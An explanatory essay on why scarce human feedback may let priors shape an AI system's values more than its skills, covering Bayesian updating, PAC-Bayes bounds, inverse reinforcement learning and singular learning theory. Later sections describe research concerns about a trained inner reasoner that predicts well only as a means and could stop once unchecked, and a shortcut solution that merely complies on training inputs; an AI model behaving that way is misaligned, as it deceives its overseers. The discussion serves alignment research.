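# Scarce alignment data: do priors matter more for an AI system's values than for its capabilities?

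## What does the argument claim?

The argument claims that an AI system's starting assumptions may decide its values even if they hardly affect its skills, because a learner has to rely on its starting assumptions where evidence is scarce. Engineers mostly pursue AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, through training. They show a system examples of good conduct, or have people judge what it produces, and adjust the system until its behaviour fits. Producing this evidence takes human time and money. Evidence for skills is much more plentiful, since the text from which the system learns grammar, chemistry and programming already exists in enormous quantities, and for many skills a machine can also set and mark the exercises.

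Suppose an assistant has access to a woman's inbox, and on its first day she approves its decision to archive three emails: a clothes shop's newsletter, an airline's discount offer and a survey from her bank. At least three policies fit her approvals. The assistant could be archiving bulk mail, emails she would not care to read, or everything it can. The next morning, her daughter's school sends a bulk message saying it is closing early. The second policy leaves that message at the top of the inbox, and the other two archive it. Her approvals are ambiguous data because they fit all three policies equally well, so what happens to the school's message depends on which policy the assistant leaned towards before she approved anything.

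### Priors and training stages

A prior is whatever a learner favours before it sees the data in question. It can be an explicit probability, or it can be implicit in a system's design or earlier training. The related term "inductive bias" covers everything other than the data that makes a learner choose one generalisation over another, including a neural network's architecture and training procedure.

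A language model is trained in several stages, and each stage provides the prior for the next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied corpus. The resulting base model can continue a document but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Midtraining continues this training on selected documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual mixture as specialised material, such as code and mathematics, and text formatted as instructions, blended with some of the general corpus. Post-training then uses demonstrations, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. Each stage typically uses less data than the one before, and the last dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller than the first. People's judgements about how the model should behave enter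 training mainly through that last dataset.

A standard form of such a judgement is the preference comparison: a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, to agree with the choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers the first answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, r₁ and r₂:

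P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this two-step process as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

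Developers use human preference data because nobody knows how to write down what people want as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this data a proxy signal for that reason, and lists the cost and complexity of collecting it among the method's main difficulties.

### The bitter lesson and its exceptions

Built-in assumptions have a poor record in AI research when the goal is to improve skills. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed seventy years of this research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a more general method overtook theirs by using far more computation for search or learning. Sutton advised researchers to build in only the methods for discovering structure and to leave out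 the structure itself, including symmetries.

Chess is a less clear example than the essay suggests. Michael Nielsen points out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second but also evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. He also complains that "ultimately", the word the lesson depends on, could mean five years or a hundred.

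Sutton's argument also depends on computation continuing to grow. He says researchers go wrong by working as if "the computation available to the agent were constant", and concedes that if it were, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to do better. He writes much less about data. In games, computation and data are nearly the same thing, since a program that plays against itself turns computation into new games, each with a clear result. But ten times the computing power yields no extra approvals from the woman who owns an inbox. Her judgements therefore fall under the case Sutton set aside as unrealistic, and the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect that priors will stop mattering there.

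ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) argues that language models are not a clean example of the lesson, because they train on text that people wrote, whereas a chess program can generate its own data. Synthetic text still depends on human knowledge, since the model that generates it learned from human writing. On this view, scaling increased the dependence on human knowledge and gave researchers less control over it. Sutton partly agrees. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a way of using massive computation and also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The most impressive recent evidence for scale therefore comes from systems that rely heavily on human data, and it is doubtful how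 much that evidence shows about a problem where human data are scarce.

The other exception is in sciences where data are scarce and researchers know the structure exactly. In lattice gauge theory, physicists represent space and time as a grid with fields on it. They can redescribe the fields independently at every grid point (a gauge transformation) without changing any measurable quantity. *Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks* (Favoni, Ipp and colleagues, 2020) compares neural networks that have this symmetry built in with ordinary convolutional networks, a standard design for images. Both kinds had to predict Wilson loops, quantities computed around closed paths on the grid, from 10,000 training examples. The team trained 2,680 ordinary networks, the largest with about 100,000 adjustable parameters. These could predict the smallest loops, one grid square in size, but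 on loops of four squares by four, even the best only predicted the average of the training data. The networks with built-in symmetry, none larger than about 40,000 parameters, predicted loops of every size accurately.

The ordinary networks did learn the symmetry approximately, but when the researchers searched for transformations that would disrupt the predictions, they found some that changed them drastically. This failure is relevant to values. The experiment kept the number of examples fixed, so it doesn't show whether a much larger dataset would have prevented the failure. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, suspects that learning such problems without the symmetry takes far more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more.

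It is tempting to file all this under small data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, give a reason not to. They trained networks on 34 million samples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, and fitted the error to a power law in training compute C, roughly F × C^−γ. If built-in symmetry were merely a head start, it would lower F and leave the exponent γ alone. They found better exponents in networks with more symmetry, so the ratio between the plain network's error and the symmetric one's grew with scale. Both errors still fall towards zero, and a prior that washes out in the end is compatible with that. In the meantime, though, the plain network falls further behind in relative terms. (Their models all fitted on a single graphics processor, so the trend may not hold at the size of a large language model.)

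The structure built into a network has to suit the task. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) gave small networks the toy task of sorting points on a ring into alternating petals. Adly compared networks that averaged over the correct rotations with networks that averaged over the same number of incorrect ones. Networks with the wrong symmetry did worse than networks with none. It remained uncertain how much data the right symmetry saved, and the more cautious of Adly's two estimates was consistent with no saving.

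Physicists can find the right symmetry in their equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, and human values look very much like such a domain. The physics results show how much a correct prior can help when data are scarce, but they give little reason to think anyone could write out the correct prior for an inbox.

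### The argument in four steps

The argument can now go in numbered form.

1. The influence of a prior fades as informative data accumulate.
2. Data that inform a system's capabilities are abundant.
3. Trustworthy data about what people intend are scarce.
4. So priors weigh more in an AI system's values than in its capabilities.

A "trustworthy" label in (3) is a judgement of what people want whose errors are known to be small, or at least unrelated to the model's own errors. The conclusion is only that priors matter more for a system's values than for its capabilities. It doesn't follow that priors fully determine those values, or that they lead to bad ones.

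Step (1) holds in Bayesian statistics under certain conditions, and it could fail where they aren't met. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Evan Hubinger grants that the effect of a prior becomes negligible with enough data, provided the prior did not rule out the truth. He denies that this describes large neural networks, because they can fit their training data perfectly, after which any further improvement comes from their inductive bias. Some commenters doubted that the phenomenon behind this claim occurs in ordinary training. Another replied that adding data to a fixed model weakens the bias, while enlarging the model with fixed data strengthens it. If so, the argument is stronger, because models keep growing while the number of the woman's approvals does not. *Position* (2024) also points out that even with infinite data, different language models can fit the data equally well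 unless the data cover every possible sequence. These objections would make priors matter for skills too. If experiments showed that large models keep their starting assumptions about skills as persistently as those about values, little of the contrast in (4) would remain.

Step (2) fails if useful text runs out, or if machines can't grade the skills people care about most. For example, a person has to read a tactful reply to an angry customer to know whether it worked.

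Step (3) is probably the most vulnerable. It fails if ordinary writing, in which people constantly say what they want, counts as trustworthy evidence of intent, or if AI models can supply judgements as good as people's. Comparisons may also be cheaper than is often assumed, since *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) lists cost-effectiveness and scalability among their advantages. But the same paper proves that post-training on preferences alone can leave a model significantly short of the best it could be, even with unlimited noise-free comparisons. The proof concerns an idealised setting in which post-training only learns how to direct requests to abilities that pretraining has already created. Where that description is accurate, scarcity is only part of the problem, and more comparisons of the same form might not solve it.

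The inference to (4) also assumes that values take about as much evidence to learn as skills do, though the numbered version leaves this out. If a few examples are enough to convey an intention, a small dataset could teach a model values as well as a vast one teaches it chemistry. Experiments that count how many examples it takes to change a model's conduct are directly relevant to this assumption.

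### How much feedback is enough?

Doubts about the quantity of data date back to at least 2018, when Leike and colleagues put the amount of feedback first on their list of challenges for reward modelling. They observed that a large enough model could learn the correct reward function if it had unlimited data from the right distribution. In the extreme case, even a lookup table would work. The practical question is whether a model can become accurate enough on a realistic budget. They estimated that annotating every film longer than forty minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about half a million hours of footage, would cost around $50 million.

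Leike and colleagues then give both sides. A capable system might need little data to learn intent, because competence at broad real-world tasks may itself require concepts such as fairness, cooperation and theory of mind (a grasp of what other people believe and want). An assistant that already has the concept of a message its user would be sorry to miss may need only a few approvals to learn that this is what the user is approving, while one that has to build the concept from word counts and sender addresses might need thousands. On the other hand, agents that lack human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. Leike and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network err badly. In that case, even many labels may not be enough, and designers may also have to supply the right inductive bias.

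They also describe a wrong prior: many modern networks extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data, so a reward model's score goes towards plus or minus infinity on extreme inputs. Suppose the woman tended to prefer the shorter of two drafts. A reward model that extended this trend in a straight line past the drafts she saw would give its highest score to a blank email.

Leike and colleagues did not take a position in 2018, when there was little evidence to decide between the two sides. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) agree, in their survey *AI Alignment*, that a reward model needs human-like priors to pick out the correct hypothesis about intent, but they hold that richer human input greatly reduces this need. In their example, a system writes mathematical proofs for a person whom a clever false proof can fool. Yes-or-no feedback rewards convincing false proofs as well as sound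 ones, while written comments or a live exchange can help to tell them apart. In the inbox example, one sentence from the woman asking the assistant to leave the school's messages alone is more informative than a hundred further approvals of archived newsletters. The assistant still needs a prior to interpret her sentence as she meant it, but that prior is about language, where data are plentiful. The survey doesn't measure how much richer input reduces the need for priors.

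### Hand-built and learned priors

So far "prior" has meant two different things, and the argument depends on which one is intended. People design a hand-built prior into a system. It might be a symmetry in a physics network or, for the inbox, a fixed list of policies with a probability assigned to each. Leike and colleagues write that one such scheme replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. If "prior" means a hand-built prior, the argument recommends a design project, and the obvious objection is Sutton's history of failed design projects.

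A learned prior is the set of expectations a model acquires in earlier training and brings to later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use "alignment priors" in this sense, to mean the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when asked to act as a given character. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened such effects without removing them.

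In the conversation with Patel, Sutton refused to call imitation of text a prior, because a prior is an initial belief about some truth and in text prediction there is no right thing to say. That objection may have some force for conversation in general, but it has less for the inbox, where there is a fact about whether the woman wanted the school's message archived, and she will soon let the assistant know.

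A 2026 test in particle physics compared the two kinds of prior directly, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. The test compared L-GATr, a network with physical symmetries built in, with OmniLearn, which learned its physics through massive pretraining. They performed about equally on three benchmarks. Both performed poorly with little labelled data for the final task and improved with more.

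If values behave in the same way, a learned prior could replace the hand-built one that nobody knows how to write. It would come largely from pretraining text, which is on the abundant side of the divide between (2) and (3). The shortage of approvals would still make the prior important, but it would no longer suggest that the prior is bad. Ji and colleagues doubt that this benefit comes automatically. They point out that a model may have read many sentences saying that people dislike being tricked, and the reward model that developers make from it may still fail to take this into account when interpreting people's feedback.

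## When does a prior still matter after the data are in?

Step (1) of the argument, that a prior's influence fades as informative data accumulate, can fail in three situations. The learner may have too little data, it may have plenty of data that fit several hypotheses equally well, or its prior may have ruled out the truth. In the third case, no amount of data helps, because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. This is mostly a hazard of hand-built lists of candidate hypotheses, while shortage and ambiguity can affect any learner. More examples of the same kind fix a shortage but do not resolve ambiguity.

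### Few data

Suppose two assistants are estimating how often the woman with the inbox approves when they propose to archive an email. The first starts with an estimate of 20% and the second with 80%. Each gives its starting estimate the weight of 20 observations, as if the first had already seen her approve 4 of 20 proposals and the second had seen her approve 16.

Statisticians model this with the beta-binomial formula. The prior is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible approval rates from 0 to 1, and its two parameters, a and b, work like counts of imaginary approvals and refusals. After n real decisions, k of them approvals, the learner adds the real counts to the imaginary ones, and its estimate of the approval rate becomes

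(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The pessimistic assistant has a = 4 and b = 16, and the optimistic one has a = 16 and b = 4. After both watch her approve 7 emails out of 10, their estimates are 11/30 and 23/30, or about 0.37 and 0.77. The gap between their estimates is 12 / (20 + n), since k cancels when one formula is subtracted from the other. The gap therefore depends on how many decisions both assistants have watched, not on what she decided. It is 0.6 at the start, 0.4 after 10 decisions and about 0.001 after 10,000.

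Whether 10,000 decisions count as many depends on how strong the assistants' priors were. If each prior had carried the weight of 2,000 observations, the assistants would still be 0.1 apart after 10,000 decisions.

An approval rate is a single number, whereas an assistant has to learn a whole rule for sorting mail. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") do similar accounting for a learner that chooses among an enormous number of rules. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, goes through several of them, and the version below follows from two results in that tutorial, a theorem of Maurer's and Pinsker's inequality. Let P be the prior, a probability distribution over rules that the learner fixes before seeing any data, and let Q be the distribution it ends up with after training on n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

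true error ≤ training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

Both errors are averages over rules drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the learner from its prior. It is expressed in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. If the learner ends up with a single rule, the divergence is the natural logarithm of one over that rule's prior probability. Ten nats then means that the prior gave the rule a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and a thousand nats means a probability with more than 430 zeros after the decimal point.

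With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the formula is about 8.3. The added term is then √(1,008.3 / 20,000), or about 0.22, for a divergence of 1,000 nats, and √(18.3 / 20,000), or about 0.03, for 10 nats. The learner with the poorer prior needs about 550,000 examples, 55 times as many, to bring its added term down to 0.03. The woman would need about fifteen years to supply them at a hundred emails a day.

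These figures are guarantees, not forecasts, so a learner with a poor prior may do much better than its bound. In one of Alquier's examples, the bound guarantees that a small image-sorting network trained on 10,000 images will have an error rate below 13.58, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first informative bounds for practical neural networks in 2017. Alquier singles out priors that depend on data as a very important way to tighten such bounds, which somewhat supports the idea that a learned prior can do what a hand-built one does.

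The tutorial also gives a bound, due to Tolstikhin and Seldin, that is tighter for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Under this bound, the added terms shrink to about 0.10 and 0.002. With the poorer prior, it still takes 55 times as much data to make the added term as small as with the better one.

All these bounds assume that the learner's examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the "true error" is the error on further draws from that distribution. If the woman's 10,000 decisions all date from months when the school sent nothing, the bound applies only to similar months, so a rule with a guaranteed error of 3% could still archive every message the school sends.

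### Ambiguous data

For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule has a convenient form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new example under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Say the assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the hypothesis that the woman wants bulk mail archived over the hypothesis that she wants uninteresting mail archived. Every shop newsletter is both bulk and uninteresting, so the two hypotheses predict her approval of archiving it equally well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million newsletters.

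Then the school's message arrives, and the assistant asks her before archiving it. She has a 98% chance of saying yes if she cares about bulk, and a 2% chance if she cares about interest. She says no. That answer is 49 times as probable under the interest hypothesis, so the odds of bulk to interest become 9 to 49, and the probability that she cares about interest rises from 10% to about 84%. A million examples that were equally probable under both hypotheses would not have changed the odds.

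The million newsletters are powerless only because they are exactly neutral. If each had favoured the second hypothesis by just 1%, about 220 of them would have cancelled the initial 9 to 1. Large datasets also tend to contain some odd cases, and a few can be enough. A learner that can ask questions has a further advantage, because it can look for the emails on which its hypotheses disagree and ask about those. Counting labels is therefore a poor measure of how much a dataset reveals about values. (Researchers have also built ambiguous fine-tuning datasets on purpose, to see which way a model leans.)

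Data about capabilities can be ambiguous too. A program can pass every test its author wrote and still be based on a misunderstanding of the task, though in such cases a machine can often supply another test that distinguishes the right interpretation from the wrong one.

### What people want and how they err

One question was enough to separate bulk mail from uninteresting mail, but other ambiguities remain no matter what an assistant observes. They arise as soon as a system tries to infer what people want from what they do.

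Inverse reinforcement learning studies this inference. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring actions, that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole set of reward functions for which a given course of behaviour is optimal. There are always many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons for this. First, a reward function that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal. Second, doubling every score doesn't change which actions are best, which is harmless. Third, two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere may lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed. For example, if the 8:10 train is both the fastest and the cheapest, a commuter who always takes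 it may want either the fastest train or the cheapest.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a few of them to remove this last ambiguity. For example, the experimenter could test whether a commuter cares more about speed or price by offering a choice in which the fastest train is not the cheapest.

Preference comparisons have a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that they identify differences in reward only within the range of answers that people compared.

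Amin and Singh's remedy works because they assume that the person behaves optimally. People don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how irrational a person is. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer sees only the actions, but Armstrong and Mindermann make the inference as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

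Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Together with an earlier theorem, this implies that whatever an assistant then does on the person's behalf, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible according to some reward function that the behaviour hasn't ruled out.

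Results of this kind usually lose their sting once the learner prefers simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that here it does not. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three absurd explanations that are all very short:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
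- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

Any explanation of behaviour, sensible or absurd, must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Absurd explanations contain little else, so they are close to the minimum possible length. A sensible explanation needs much more information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person's wants and errors would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They admit that their claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture with qualitative support.

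Their other result, about opposites, is on firmer ground. Take the correct explanation, reverse the sign of the reward, and reverse the planner so that it minimises where it used to maximise. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. They illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has strong cards, her opponent Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging by the probabilities of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. In that hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. (The proofs require a "reasonable" programming language, because in a language designed for the purpose the correct explanation could be the shortest. Nobody has a settled definition of "reasonable", but it would be odd to rest the alignment of an AI system on such a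 language turning up by luck.)

This is a second reason, besides the number of examples, to distinguish values from capabilities. All the rival explanations of Alice make the same predictions about her, so a system that only has to predict her can use any of them. But a system that plays on her behalf, with better judgement than hers, will try to win her money under one explanation and lose it under another. Even perfect data about her behaviour would only let the system predict her, without determining what she values.

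### Which assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". How strong they have to be matters a great deal, since an assumption as weak as "people mostly try to get what they want" would be easy to supply.

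Most work in the field makes the strong assumption that people are noisily optimal, meaning that they choose better actions more often, according to a known formula. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, under this assumption, an observer can determine a reward function up to an added constant by watching two agents who share it but live in suitably different environments or discount the future at different rates. The constant makes no difference to behaviour, so this removes the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described.

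But the formula has to be right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed slight errors in it for the field's three most common models of behaviour. Under all three, any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward far from the truth. So can any error about how the environment responds to actions. Even with a correct model, the inferred reward may be a poor guide in a new environment, though under the two noisy models it is fairly reliable in the old one. These are worst-case results for unlimited data, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting the set of possible rewards, or putting probabilities on them (which means having a prior), might soften the conclusion.

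Practical successes suggest that the worst case is not typical, at least when a system is used in situations similar to those it learned from. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to date, in which Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The system learned from choices among roads and recommends roads, so it had little need to extrapolate. Economists face a harder case when they use inferred preferences to predict the effects of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust find the same identification problem at the centre of both inverse reinforcement learning and the economic study of dynamic discrete choice.

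A weaker assumption can also help a lot. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data along with the reward. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in small grid worlds, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and gave a neural network 8,000 demonstrations. They then measured how much of the maximum possible true reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

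| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Plans the same way in similar tasks, nothing more | 2.6% |
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal, as a starting point that the data can correct | 86.4% |
| True reward known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues raised the share from almost nothing to 86%, with the same number of demonstrations, by first training the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then letting it adapt. They did not have to specify the demonstrators' biases. The network without this initial training was no worse at predicting what demonstrators would do. When tested on optimal demonstrators with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the network with the initial training. Yet its inferred rewards were close to worthless, as Armstrong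 and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect, so choosing between the networks by predictive accuracy would have favored the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

The experiment used simulated demonstrators whose rewards were scores on a grid, so the percentages won't carry over to people. But it does show that a prior can decide the outcome even when it is loose and wrong in detail.

Another approach is to intervene instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns which ones pay off, while an AI system sees only the picks. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes, so the option seems to succeed 70% of the time. This user behaves exactly like a clear-sighted user whose option really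 does succeed 70% of the time. The paper proves that, for a fixed misperception like this one, the system's odds between "biased" and "unbiased" stay where they started however long it watches. As with the million newsletters, more of the same data doesn't help, and here no natural example will ever break the tie.

They found a test that detects confirmation bias, in which users discount whatever contradicts their existing beliefs. The system makes one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who was already nearly certain of it keeps choosing it. The test is uninformative for a user with a fixed misperception who never mistakes a failure for a success, and it requires the system to spoil the user's results on purpose. They leave open whether the system could ever detect confirmation bias just by watching.

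A system can also consider both explanations and report its uncertainty. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for decisions in multi-round games, estimating preferences together with habits such as repeating the last move. The two sets of estimates start out independent but become correlated, because either a stronger preference or a stronger habit can explain the same choice. Estimating them together doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it keeps the system from being confident about a preference that may be only a habit.

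The woman can tell the assistant what she wants, but strictly speaking that is more behaviour, which a perverse enough planner could also explain. Taking her at her word means assuming that she usually knows what she wants and says it. Everyone makes that assumption and it is usually right, but it has to come from outside the record of her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also looking for evidence inside the agent. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it calculates the odds of the cards or studies Bob's manner, provided one knew what its internal variables stood for.

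### Priors that contain everything

There is a standard reason to think that the choice of prior hardly matters for a sufficiently general learner. A universal prior is one that spreads probability over all computable hypotheses, for instance by treating the data as the output of a randomly chosen program. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, then some constant c exists such that, for every possible dataset x,

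P(x) ≥ c × Q(x)

Taking logarithms shows that the total loss of the learner that uses P, over all the data it will ever see, can exceed that of the learner that uses Q by at most ln(1/c). Suppose this limit is 1,000 nats. Spread over a trillion words of text, the extra loss per word is negligible. Over 10,000 human judgements, it could average 0.1 nats each, enough to make a real difference to what the learner concludes. Any two universal priors eventually converge, but they can disagree badly when examples are limited.

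The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws from this the more worrying conclusion that a learner with a clumsy universal prior will often do best by first learning a better prior and then reasoning with it. He imagines a programming language so inefficient that every character has to appear ten times. The shortest program for some complicated data might then begin with an interpreter for a more sensible language, with the rest of the program written in that language. He suggests that a very broad learner, such as a neural network, may similarly come to contain a reasoner with better expectations about the world than the network started with.

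Christiano thinks the simplest good inner reasoners will be goal-directed, and that many different goals would lead such a reasoner to predict well during training. The training data then fit those goals equally well, so their relative odds stay where the prior set them, and the prior depends on which goals are easiest to specify. If the reasoner that training produces predicts well only as a means to something else, it could stop once nobody can check its predictions. He also worries that the expectations a network learns may serve agents with simple goals better than agents that must answer harder questions about what people would want, which would put aligned systems at a competitive disadvantage.

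The least secure step is his claim that the simplest good reasoners have goals, which he supports with an argument but no experiment. He says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice, but he considers it a huge obstacle for theory. He would like to give the original system a prior so good that nothing inside the system can do better. He wants to learn this prior rather than write a list of human values by hand, and he thought the idea was plausible enough to try first.

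### From Bayes' rule to gradient training

The learners described so far follow Bayes' rule, but developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce its error. The two methods are related. For example, penalising large weights during training corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight. But training produces a single set of weights rather than a set of hypotheses with odds, so where a Bayesian learner would stay at 9 to 1, a network generally ends up behaving in one way or the other.

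Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes what Bayes' rule does with models like neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same thing. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment. They compare two solutions that a network might reach. One is accurate but complicated. The other is simpler and slightly less accurate, and occupies a broader region of the space of possible weights. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution after n examples is

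Δλ × ln n − g × n

Here g is the accurate solution's advantage in average error per example, and Δλ is the difference in complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient. Since n grows much faster than its logarithm, the formula eventually favors the accurate solution. But this can take a lot of data. If the accurate solution is better by 0.01 nats per example and its learning coefficient is 50 higher, then after 10,000 examples the formula gives 460 − 100 = 360 nats in favor of the simple solution, which is overwhelming support. The accurate solution is favored only after about 54,500 examples.

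An ordinary prior over the weights is enough to produce this preference, so no one has to build it in. Unlike in the newsletter case, the data here favour the right answer, but a moderate amount of data is still not enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear that human values, with their many exceptions and fine distinctions, are the complicated solution, and that the simple one is a shortcut that complies on most training inputs. They add that developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, giving up a little accuracy for less complexity, which could push the model further towards the shortcut.

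Under this theory, the simpler solution can be the better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues trained small language-model-style networks to do linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. The simple solution was arguably better. In the inbox example, it's unclear whether "archive what she wouldn't care to read" is simpler than "archive bulk mail", but it could be for a network that already has a good concept of what people care about.

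That experiment is also evidence that the Bayesian picture applies to gradient training, since the network's path over many steps resembled the way Bayesian odds shift over many examples. But the two processes differ. Most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian learners, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under Bayes' rule. A network can also turn out differently depending on whether it sees the same documents early or late in training, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order. It therefore isn't safe to assume that pretraining simply sets the odds for post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions help determine which data it gets next, which breaks the assumption of independent examples behind the bounds above. For example, an assistant that archives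 the school's messages without asking may never receive the objection that would have reversed its odds.

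## How scarce is trustworthy data about what people want?

Steps (2) and (3) of the argument are that evidence about skills is plentiful and that trustworthy evidence about intentions is not. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the best place to check is a model whose makers released everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and lists the data for every stage of training.

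### One model's data

The table shows what went into Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary conversation. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Amount | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | The text itself |
| Midtraining text | 100 billion tokens | The text itself |
| Demonstrations | 2,152,112 | Mostly answers that other models wrote |
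| Preference comparisons | 259,922 | The sizes of the two models that answered, or a GPT model's verdict |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and exact instructions | 122,000 tasks | A program |
| Reinforcement learning on chat | 49,950 tasks | Another language model |

The 122,000 checkable tasks provide more evidence than their number suggests, because a program can check every new attempt at each one. It compares a mathematical answer with a reference, runs code against tests, or checks that a reply obeys the constraints in the prompt. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on a pool of about 105,000 tasks, and the model was still improving when limited computing power forced them to stop. As in the games Sutton had in mind, more computation produced new evidence. The checks do have flaws.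 Language models wrote many of the code tests, and the team kept a problem if a model's solution passed more than 80% of its tests, then deleted the tests it failed.

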